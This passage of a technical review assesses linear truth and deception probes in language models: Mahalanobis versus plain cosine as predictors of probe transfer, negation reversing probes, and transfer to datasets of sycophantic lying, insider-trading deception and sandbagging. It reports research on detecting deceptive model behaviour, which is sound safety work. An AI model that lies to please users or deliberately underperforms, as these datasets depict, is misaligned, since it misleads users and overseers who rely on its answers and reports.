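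### A near-straight line between the two measures

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was the first paper to report how closely the Mahalanobis cosine follows transfer between truth probes. For each pair of datasets, it compared the cosine between the two probes with the transferred probe's AUROC. A linear fit using the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2$ = 0.98), compared with 56% for plain cosine. In the paper's simulations with five kinds of noise, some with very heavy tails, $R^2$ was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.01 and 0.55 for plain cosine.

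Ying and colleagues extended the comparison to 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on gender, and eight standard language tasks such as recognising sentiment or topic. They trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the others in the same group. They trained the native probe and estimated the covariance on half of the target data, then measured the transferred probe's AUROC on the other half.

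| Model and concept | $R^2$, Mahalanobis cosine | $R^2$, plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, truth | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama 70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B, standard language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama 8B, truth | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B, truth | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The Llama 70B results in the table are from layer 33. At layers 20, 50 and 65, the Mahalanobis cosine's $R^2$ for truth was 0.99, 0.96 and 0.98.

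These figures somewhat understate how well plain cosine tracks transfer, because $R^2$ is lower when the relationship is curved as well as when it is scattered. When *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared only the rank order of the pairs, the squared correlation was 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.75 for the plain one. Plain cosine therefore predicted fairly well which pairs in that paper would transfer better, but not how well they would transfer. The 0.06 for the standard language tasks is probably too low for curvature to explain.

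The variances of the individual dimensions are not enough to predict transfer accuracy. When Ying and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.44 for truth and from 0.94 to 0.002 for the standard tasks. The low-variance and high-variance directions lie along the axes in the two-dimensional examples, but in a real model they are combinations of many dimensions, which only the full matrix captures.

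Ying and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the line. If the classes are equally common and the native probe comes from linear discriminant analysis, the Mahalanobis cosine between the transferred and native probes is

$$\cos_\Sigma = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1 + z^2/4}{1 + s^2/4}}$$

where $s$ is the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio and $z$ is the Fisher distance. The reason is easier to see after a little rearranging. Code the labels as 0 and 1. The variance of the transferred probe's scores over all examples is its within-class variance times $1 + s^2/4$, and it follows that the scores have a correlation of $s/\sqrt{4 + s^2}$ with the labels. The native probe's correlation with the labels is $z/\sqrt{4 + z^2}$ by the same reasoning. Dividing one by the other gives the theorem:

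$$\cos_\Sigma = \frac{s/\sqrt{4 + s^2}}{z/\sqrt{4 + z^2}}$$

Dividing the transferred probe's correlation with the labels by the native probe's gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. This works because the native discriminant probe's score is, up to scale and a constant, the best linear prediction of the label, so the prediction error is uncorrelated with any linear score. The transferred probe's correlation with the labels is therefore its correlation with the native probe multiplied by the native probe's correlation with the labels. For (1, 0.3) on the noisy axis, the transferred probe's correlation with the labels is 0.16 and the native probe's is 0.71, which gives the 0.23 in the table.

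When the native probe is close to perfect, $z$ is large, the denominator is close to 1, and the Mahalanobis cosine is simply $s/\sqrt{4 + s^2}$. Both this and $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$ are S-shaped functions of $s$ that level off at a similar rate, so plotting one against the other removes most of the curvature:

| Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC from the theorem | Straight line with slope 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
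| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The slope in the middle is exactly $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. It rises to 0.63 and then drops towards zero as the AUROC approaches its ceiling. Ying and colleagues fitted slopes to their data that were close to 0.56 and mostly a little below it, as expected when some points lie near the ceiling.

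### Four conditions that break the line

The choice of native probe matters most in practice, because many researchers use the difference of class means. When that difference was the native probe, $R^2$ on the truth data fell from 0.98 to 0.79. This probe is not generally the best linear predictor of the labels, so a transferred probe can correlate with it by sharing its noise.

Mahalanobis cosine can rank transferred probes in the wrong order when it is measured against the difference of means. In the example from the introduction to probes, the class difference is (2, 2) and the within-class variances are 4 and 1. A transferred probe (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.76, and (0, 1) has 0.92. Their Mahalanobis cosines with the difference of means are 0.89 and 0.71, so the worse probe has the higher cosine. Measured against the discriminant probe, the cosines are 0.60 and 0.95, the same order as the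 AUROCs.

Weighting by the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance also makes the relationship between Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC nonlinear. The cosine then equals exactly $s/z$, which does not level off as AUROC does. On the truth data, this change lowered $R^2$ to 0.83.

When Fisher distances are small, AUROC is still nearly linear in Mahalanobis cosine for each target dataset, but the slope differs between datasets. In the first of the two-dimensional examples, the cosine is 1.00 but the AUROC is only 0.92, because even the native probe can do no better. On a dataset with widely separated classes, a cosine of 1.00 would go with an AUROC of 1. In simulations with Fisher distances from 0.1 to 2, a single line fitted to all the points had an $R^2$ of 0.67.

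Finally, the classes have to be about equally common. A probe with an $s$ of 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 however rare the positive examples are, but its correlation with the labels drops from 0.71 when half of the examples are positive to 0.20 when 1% are. If the native probe is near perfect, the Mahalanobis cosine falls by the same amount. In simulations with positive shares from 50% down to 0.4%, $R^2$ fell to 0.84. This problem would affect anyone looking for rare events, such as deception in everyday use.

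### How much the theorem explains

The theorem explains why plain cosine fails, but it explains transfer less well. With a near-perfect native probe, the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. AUROC measures how well the same scores separate the same labels. Because the two measures share this data, a linear fit between them with an $R^2$ of 0.98 is much less surprising than it would be if the probes' geometry had predicted transfer independently.

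Using the cosine also saves no work. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that training the native probe requires labelled target data, and with those labels one can measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly. They suggest finding the native direction with an unsupervised method instead, which would make the whole calculation label-free, since the total covariance needs no labels either. They have not tested this, and the result for difference-of-means probes suggests that it would work only if the unsupervised direction were close to the discriminant one.

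The Fisher distances behind the claim that all datasets share one slope also look too large. Ying and colleagues say the slopes agree to within 0.5% when $z$ is above 20, and they report values above 20 for every dataset. The average for truth at layer 33 of Llama 70B is 285, which would put the class means 285 standard deviations apart, and the largest value, from Qwen, is 2,725. Even the smallest value, 22, would mean that the best probe misorders fewer than one pair in $10^{50}$. That seems implausible for guessing a Twitter user's gender, which is one of the tasks. Ying and colleagues report native AUROCs above 0.95 for the datasets, but that requires an $s$ of only 2.3, and an AUROC of 0.999 requires only 4.4.

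The likely cause is a shortage of examples. The Fisher distances were computed on the training half of each dataset, which held at most about 2,000 examples and fewer than 200 for the smallest dataset, while Llama 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions. With so few examples, chance differences between the class means look large compared with the variation in the sample. If 2,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions are split into two classes that do not differ, the estimated Fisher distance will be about 2 when the true distance is 0. With 1,900 dimensions, the estimate will be about 9.

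When there are more dimensions than examples, the sample covariance has no inverse. To compute the discriminant direction anyway, Ying and colleagues added 0.000001 to every diagonal entry. If they did the same for the Fisher distances, a gap of only 0.285 between the class means, along directions in which the sample shows no within-class variation, would produce a $z$ of 285. The true distances may well be below 10. At a $z$ of 3, the predicted slope is 0.47 instead of 0.56, so the theorem would give no reason to expect all datasets to fall on a single line.

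Overfitting could explain why the measured $R^2$ values are so high. With more dimensions than examples, a probe can fit the labels of its training half almost exactly, so its scores on that half nearly match the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine between this probe and a transferred probe, computed on the same half, is then close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. In that case, the high $R^2$ would mostly show that a transferred probe's success on one half of a dataset predicts its success on the other half.

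Ying and colleagues tried a standard correction for small samples, and $R^2$ hardly changed. But the correction altered only the covariance, and the native probe was still estimated from the same examples. A better test would estimate the covariance on target examples that the native probe has not seen, or first reduce the activations to a few hundred dimensions so that there are more examples than dimensions. The algebra would hold either way, but it is still unclear how close to linear the relationship would be with a properly estimated native probe.

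### Estimating transfer without labels

Related research estimates accuracy on new data without target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on an earlier observation that, across many neural networks, accuracy on a new kind of data often rises linearly with accuracy on the old. Where this happens, the share of examples on which two networks give the same answer in the new data also rises linearly with the share in the old, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement between many pairs of networks, then use it to convert each network's known accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new data.

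*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) showed that the same pattern arises with linear classifiers and normally distributed classes. According to Ying and colleagues, the similarity between classifiers in this theory is algebraically the same as the Mahalanobis cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful in this role, because the correlation between two probes' scores on unlabelled data helps predict accuracy that nobody has measured. But the method requires a collection of classifiers and labelled data from the old context, and it works only where accuracy itself follows a line. Baek and colleagues proved that the scatter around the agreement line has a lower bound proportional to the scatter around the accuracy line. Some truth probes have shown large failures and reversals, and in such cases one can't assume that accuracy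 follows a line.

### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a different correction to plain cosine. To predict the next word, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation vector with an output vector for each word in its vocabulary. If we stretched or skewed all the output vectors in the same way and applied a compensating change to the activations, every dot product would stay the same, and so would the model's predictions. The angles between its concept directions would change, however, so training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary cosine.

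To choose among the possible angles, Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently, such as language and gender, be perpendicular. They call any way of measuring angles that satisfies this a causal inner product. Assuming that such concepts are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are differences between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the output vectors with every word counted once. Their assumptions still leave one free number for each dimension, and they chose the simplest option without a principle to justify it.

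In a test of the formula on 27 concepts in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, most unrelated concepts came out nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as pairs of languages, formed visible groups. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that this near-perpendicularity appears "practically everywhere", including places where it should not. It is therefore weak evidence for the formula, especially since random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

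The causal inner product and the Mahalanobis cosine both replace plain cosine with a covariance-weighted one, but for different purposes. Park and colleagues' causal inner product uses one matrix, computed from the model's vocabulary, for every dataset. The angle between two directions is therefore the same whether an unrelated feature of the target texts varies by 0.01 or by 20, so it cannot explain why a probe works on one dataset and fails on another.

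Their analysis suggests that probes from different contexts may diverge because they also learn features that correlate with the concept in their training data. If the French texts in a training set are mostly about men, a probe for French will partly learn to detect men, whereas a direction built from matched word pairs will not. The probe could then lose accuracy on French texts about women, even if the model represents French the same way in those texts too.

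## Truth probes tested on other datasets

A truth probe can learn any feature that separates the true sentences from the false ones in its training data, even if that feature is unrelated to truth. Testing the probe on other datasets helps show what it has learned, because a feature that tracks truth in sentences about cities may not do so in sentences about numbers. The studies below largely agree about the effect of negation, but they disagree about whether language models have a general truth direction.

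### Transfer between topics

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of short, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They trained probes on activations from LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, taken at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. Swapping activations around that position affected whether the model called the statement true.

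In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. This held for all three fitting methods. The two datasets have little in common on the surface, but they could share a link between truth and text probability, since true sentences tend to be more probable than false ones.

To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and log-probability have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially where the correlation is negative, as it is for statements with "not". The truth probes must therefore detect something besides probability. But because the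 statements are all uncontroversial, the probes could still be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true.

Probes that transfer equally well can still differ in how much their directions affect a model's answers. Marks and Tegmark trained two probes on statements about cities, and both classified Spanish translations about equally well. They added each probe's direction to the 13B model's activations while it judged false translations. The difference-of-means direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true translations, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction.

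### Why negation can reverse a probe

Azaria and Mitchell built truth probes by training small neural networks on a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method on statements containing "not", and its accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025).

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a two-dimensional truth subspace. One direction, $t_G$, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other, $t_P$, also separates them, but the opposite way round for negated statements. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out noise and everything unrelated to truth, the activation is

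$$a = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

The class difference is then $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

So the probe transfers if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, drops to chance accuracy if they are equally long, and reverses its predictions if $t_P$ is longer. The table shows all three cases, with $t_G$ of length 1 and perpendicular to $t_P$, and a noise of 1 in every direction.

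| Length of $t_P$ | Cosine between the two class differences | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The probe's score on affirmative statements goes up as its transfer gets worse, so a high score in the training context doesn't mean the probe will transfer well. A probe along $t_G$ alone would score 0.92 on both kinds of statement in every row.

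Marks and Tegmark had suggested that the second feature might be a close association between the things a sentence mentions. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish this association from truth. In Marks and Tegmark's data, truth correlates with log-probability at 0.85 for statements about cities and at −0.63 for the negated versions.

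Vicidomini (*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, 2026) measured the reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by writing true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated form. On new facts, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative statements and 0.079 for negated ones. The general direction, the sum of the affirmative and negated directions, scored 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated class differences was −0.415. If those differences are about equally long, $t_P$ is 1.6 times as long as $t_G$.

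Bürger and colleagues used this structure to build a better lie detector. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes how the detector is fitted. The procedure first centres the activations and finds a truth direction by least squares. It then uses logistic regression to find a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. The final score is a weighted sum of the activation's projections onto these two directions, plus a constant, so the detector is still a single linear probe. The second direction can only correct for negated statements scoring higher or lower overall.

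The detector was about 94% accurate on lies that a model told in 52 realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. A reader of the forum summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether $t_G$ might be a mixture of simpler features, and Bürger replied that they could not rule this out.

### Negation at different layers and in different models

The balance between the two directions changes with depth. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw statements about cities and their negations separate in opposite directions in early layers, in perpendicular directions further on, and in aligned directions in later layers. The three rows of the table above show these cases from bottom to top.

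Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed the change through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions. It transferred well in the middle layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ for 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of $t_P$ and $t_G$, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions rises from about −0.6 at layer 7 to 0 at layer 12.

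Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth in language models. Their claim that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity is misleading. Every statement in an affirmative dataset has the same polarity, so a probe that captured only polarity would score 0.5 on both the affirmative and the negated statements. A score near 0 requires a feature that depends on truth and polarity together, such as association.

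In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues attribute probes' failures on negation to the limited ability of weaker models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in the two Llama-2-7B models, four in the 13B and 8B models, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues don't attribute the failures to the probing method because four kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models.

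These counts make their evidence look stronger than it is, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success. They also tested only one layer per model, the one with the highest ratio of variance between true and false statements to variance within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. The same model might have passed on more topics a few layers later. More capable models may well separate truth from association at an earlier stage, but testing one layer can't show whether less capable models separate them later or not at all.

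### From statements to question answering

Probes trained on one dataset often lose accuracy on others, even without negation. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of such probes dropped by about 25%, but that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks. Their paper, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, takes this transfer as support for the "optimistic hypothesis" that one boundary could separate true from false across tasks.

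Azizian and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion a year later. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, and a second language model judged whether each answer was correct. The datasets covered general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), and arithmetic and word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on the last layer's activations at the token that ends the answer.

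Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets, but AUROC dropped substantially for most other combinations. Most plain cosines between the probes were below 0.5. A pair's cosine correlated at 0.59 with its transfer, measured relative to the native probe. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

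The word "orthogonal" in their title is too strong for these cosines. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, even a cosine of 0.4 is far above chance and a sign of shared structure. The correlation of 0.59 also does not establish their claim that the angle between the probes causes the failures. It leaves 65% of the variation in transfer unexplained, and it rests on only 21 different cosines, because each pair of tasks has two transfer scores but one cosine.

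Their second explanation is that the activations from different tasks form separate clusters. Shifting all of a task's activations by the same amount doesn't change its AUROC, so the clusters could explain a misplaced threshold but not the low AUROCs.

They also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks kept largely different dimensions. For most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the dimensions overlapped, compared with more than 30% for pairs where the probes transferred well. This is weak evidence of separate truth directions, because when several dimensions carry similar information, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily.

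Bao and colleagues had found better transfer to question answering. They trained probes on affirmative and negated statements from all six topics, using layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes scored above chance on sentences that joined two statements with "and" or "or", although "or" was harder for three of the topics. The probes also transferred to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and to the model's own answers to TriviaQA. They generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on it, but the MMLU-trained probes had only about 4,000 training examples for 4,096 dimensions, so they may have fitted noise.

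The same study used one of the probes to filter the model's TriviaQA answers, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore accepted 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. If correct and wrong answers had been equally common, its accuracy would have been 64%. Bao and colleagues describe the probes as generalising well. Azizian and colleagues compare each transferred probe with the native one, and might have counted a result like this as a failure.

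### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tries to reconcile the two positions. It tests ten datasets on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaging layer-33 activations over the assistant's response. Five datasets contain true and false claims of different kinds: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical, logical, fictional (Frodo carried the Ring) and ethical. Three come from earlier deception research and involve insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. The last two, on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, are new.

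Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, and to some of the deception datasets. Negation could explain part of this success. The researchers asked a language model to turn true claims into false ones, and one of its methods was to insert "not" or "no". Negation may therefore be more common among the false claims in four of the five datasets, so probes could use it as a shortcut in all four. But if a third of the false claims and none of the true ones contained a negation, a probe that detected only negation would have an AUROC of just 0.67. The shortcut could not by itself explain a score like the 0.99 for a definitional probe on empirical claims.

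The sycophancy dataset uses multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. The researchers first recorded the model's answer to each question on its own. They then asked again with a biography in which the user has a doctorate and names a preferred answer. If the user preferred a different answer and the model switched to it, the researchers counted the response as a sycophantic lie. The honest counterpart uses the same question and biography, except that the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone cannot distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

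Truth probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on this dataset, and the sycophancy probe also did poorly on the five kinds of truth. Lying may not be the reason. In one version, the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so every sycophantic answer was wrong and every honest one was right. A probe that could detect whether an answer was true should have separated them, whatever the model's motive. The answers also differ from the training statements in other ways, since they give a letter and follow a hard question and a long biography. A control with the same questions and format but no pressure from the user would show how much of the failure is due to sycophancy.

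For the expectation-inverted dataset, the researchers prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects false statements, so the researchers label false statements honest and true ones lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of ordinary truth.

This probe's AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements suggests that it tracks literal truth, in reverse, more than it tracks dishonesty. If it had learned whether a statement goes against the user's expectations, its AUROC should be near 1, because users expect ordinary statements to be true. If it had learned literal truth with the labels reversed, its AUROC would be near 0. Flipping the probe's sign would still give an AUROC of only 0.72, well below the native probes' 0.95 or more, so it must also have learned something specific to the dishonest prompt.

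In the other direction, ordinary truth probes scored close to chance on the expectation-inverted data, which is harder to explain. A probe for literal truth should also score near 0 there, because only the labels have changed, not the truth of the statements. The instruction to be dishonest must therefore change the activations, so that true and false statements no longer differ clearly along the usual direction.

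### Base models and chat models

The same study compared chat models with their base models, which were trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. It trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims and tested them on sycophantic lying. For Llama 70B, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. For an 8B model, it was 0.74 and 0.59. The directions of the sycophancy and truth probes were also less similar to each other in the chat models.

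The researchers suggest that this further training separates sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Because both models in a pair are given the same kind of task, this comparison avoids some of the problems with comparing sycophancy to simple statements. But in two pairs of Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the researchers used a penalty on the probe's weights 10,000 times as strong as in their main experiments. The gap may therefore reflect how the probe was fitted as much as it reflects a difference between the models.

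The link to behaviour is more speculative. The Llama 70B chat model gave sycophantic answers to only 8.5% of the questions, and the comparison does not show that moving the directions closer together would reduce that rate.

### Pairs where cosine and transfer disagree

The studies give examples of three of the four possible combinations of plain cosine and transfer:

| Training and target data | Model | Plain cosine | Transfer |
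|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional to empirical truth | Llama 70B | near 0 | AUROC 0.99 |
| Sycophantic lying to definitional truth | Llama 70B | near 0 | AUROC 0.60 |
| Affirmative to negated statements | Qwen 1.5B | −0.42 | AUROC 0.08 |
| TriviaQA and Natural Questions | Qwen 7B | above 0.7 | good |

The first two pairs are the clearest evidence against relying on plain cosine, because they come from the same model and layer and differ only in transfer. The Mahalanobis cosine does distinguish them. Poulis and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained one probe on bare statements and another on the same statements inside a question about correctness. The cosines between such probes were low, but for simple facts about cities, the probe trained on bare statements also worked on the question prompts in all but a few layers.

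Neither Azizian and colleagues nor *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* names a pair of truth probes with a high plain cosine but poor transfer, although the earlier example with a noisy axis shows that such a pair is possible. Such pairs may be rare if truth datasets all have high variance in much the same directions, because a probe would already have learned to avoid those directions in training. A high plain cosine between truth probes may therefore be better evidence of transfer in practice than the theory guarantees, while a low one is weak evidence either way.

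### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the probe judges | Token | Layer | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Given statements | Final punctuation | 15 of 40 (13B) | One dataset, or two opposite ones |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | End of answer | 28 of 28 | One task |
| Bao and colleagues | Given statements, then answers | Last token | 12 of 32 (8B) | Six topics, both polarities |
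| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Mostly given statements | Average over response | 33 of 80 | One dataset |

The most important difference between the datasets is probably whether they use given statements or the model's own answers. In the statement datasets, the same fact usually appears in a true and a false version, so the model's knowledge of the subject is about the same for both classes. A model's wrong answers to trivia questions are mostly on subjects where its knowledge is limited, and a probe can learn to recognise those questions. In arithmetic, a wrong answer may come from a calculation error. Probes trained on trivia and arithmetic could then point in different directions even if the model had a general representation of truth, because the easiest way to predict errors differs between the two tasks. Yu and colleagues found that such probes can learn how much probability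 the model gives an answer, which is consistent with this explanation.

This cannot be the whole explanation, since Bao and colleagues' probes had some success on the model's own TriviaQA answers. But those probes were trained on six topics and both polarities, which makes it harder for them to rely on a feature like association. Azizian and colleagues' single-task probes lacked that variety in their training data. They also trained probes on several tasks at once, which did not close the gap, but those tasks all used the model's own answers.

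Probes also transfer less well to harder tasks. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on a simple factual task had an AUROC of about 0.6 when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country. A probe trained on the counting task itself reached 0.75, so the transferred probe kept about 40% of that margin above chance. The drop began when the list grew from two cities to three. Poor transfer to multi-step problems such as GSM8K's may therefore reflect a weak linear signal in the target data more than a change of direction.

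Token position and layer are less likely to explain the conflict, though Azizian and colleagues did not rule them out. They got similar results with two other models, at the token before the end of the answer and at a layer three quarters of the way through. But both layers they tested are late in the model, while the studies with better transfer used layers in the first half. Azizian and colleagues also did not test activations averaged over the whole answer.

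Finally, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* chose its layer, probe type, token averaging and penalty strength by how well probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, then reported transfer among the same five. Its high scores are therefore closer to the best transfer that tuning can find than to what a probe would achieve if the target data had not been used to choose its settings. Azizian and colleagues instead tuned their penalty on each probe's own training task.

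A direct test would train separate probes on given statements and on a model's own answers to the same questions, using the same layer, token position and number of examples. Poulis and colleagues list the relation between these two kinds of truth as a question for future work.

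## Whether failed transfer rules out a shared truth direction

Truth probes trained on two datasets can have a low cosine similarity and fail on each other's data even if the model has a truth direction that works on both. Training a probe finds one direction that works on the training data, not every direction that does, so both probes may have missed the shared one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* makes this argument in response to Azizian and colleagues, who concluded from such failures in question answering that the model represents truth separately in the two datasets. The paper's hypothesis is that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work in all domains to some that work in only one.

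### Directions that a probe overlooks

Suppose true and false statements differ by 2 along one axis in both domain A and domain B. They also differ by 6 along a second axis in A only, and by 6 along a third axis in B only. Within each class, the standard deviation along every axis is 1. The discriminant probes are then (2, 6, 0) for A and (2, 0, 6) for B, with a cosine of 0.1. The probe from A has an AUROC of 0.67 in B, where B's own probe is almost perfect. The shared direction, (1, 0, 0), scores 0.92 in both domains, but the probe from A gives it little weight because the second axis has a stronger signal in A. If the second axis had a standard deviation of 5 in B, the probe from A would score only 0.54 there, while the shared direction would still score 0.92.

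Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, searched for overlooked directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios. It had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They then took the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations vary most and looked for a small subset that would transfer better, still fitting the probe's weights on role-play data alone. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. A probe trained on sandbagging reached 0.869 on that task.

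The search used target labels to choose the components, so it could have succeeded without any shared concept. Even if the two datasets were unrelated, about half of the 100 components would rank the classes the same way in both by chance, and the search could keep those. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target data, using a language model to judge from the examples at both ends of each component whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. This is good evidence that the original probe left out something useful for insider trading, but weak evidence that it did so for sandbagging.

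### Joint probes and repeated projection

The main evidence in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* comes from a joint probe, a single probe trained on data pooled from several domains. The joint probe did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe, even though the probes for sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying had transferred poorly to ordinary truth.

To find further directions, the researchers used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. INLP trains a probe, scales its direction to a vector $v$ of length 1, and replaces every activation $x$ with

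$$x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

The first probe now gives every example the same score. INLP then trains a second probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats the process. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

The researchers' version, Stratified INLP, has two stages. The first runs INLP on the pooled data to find general directions. The second removes those directions and runs INLP on each domain separately to find directions that work only in that domain. Between these stages, the researchers also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains.

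The first five joint directions had high accuracy in every domain. Most second-stage directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. But the paper gives the number of directions removed before the second stage as 4, 14 and 21 in different places. Removing more directions makes the remainder look more domain-specific, because each removal takes away information that several domains share.

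Finding five perpendicular directions also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has five representations of truth. *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, a LessWrong post, applied the same kind of repeated projection to a method that finds truth probes without labels. At least 20 perpendicular probes worked. In one model, removing the first lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. But removing the class difference alone lowered accuracy to about 50%.

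The discussion under the post gives a simple case of how this can happen. If every positive example is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every negative example is at (−1, −1, …, −1), each axis classifies them perfectly, but all the axes carry the same signal. Removing the single direction (1, 1, …, 1) removes that signal from every axis. The five general truth directions could also carry copies of one signal.

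### Erasing one kind of truth

To look for directions shared by some domains but not others, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). LEACE changes the activations just enough to make the two class means equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that once the means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. Their method rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance, projects out the direction that correlates with the label, and undoes the rescaling. With two classes, this amounts to

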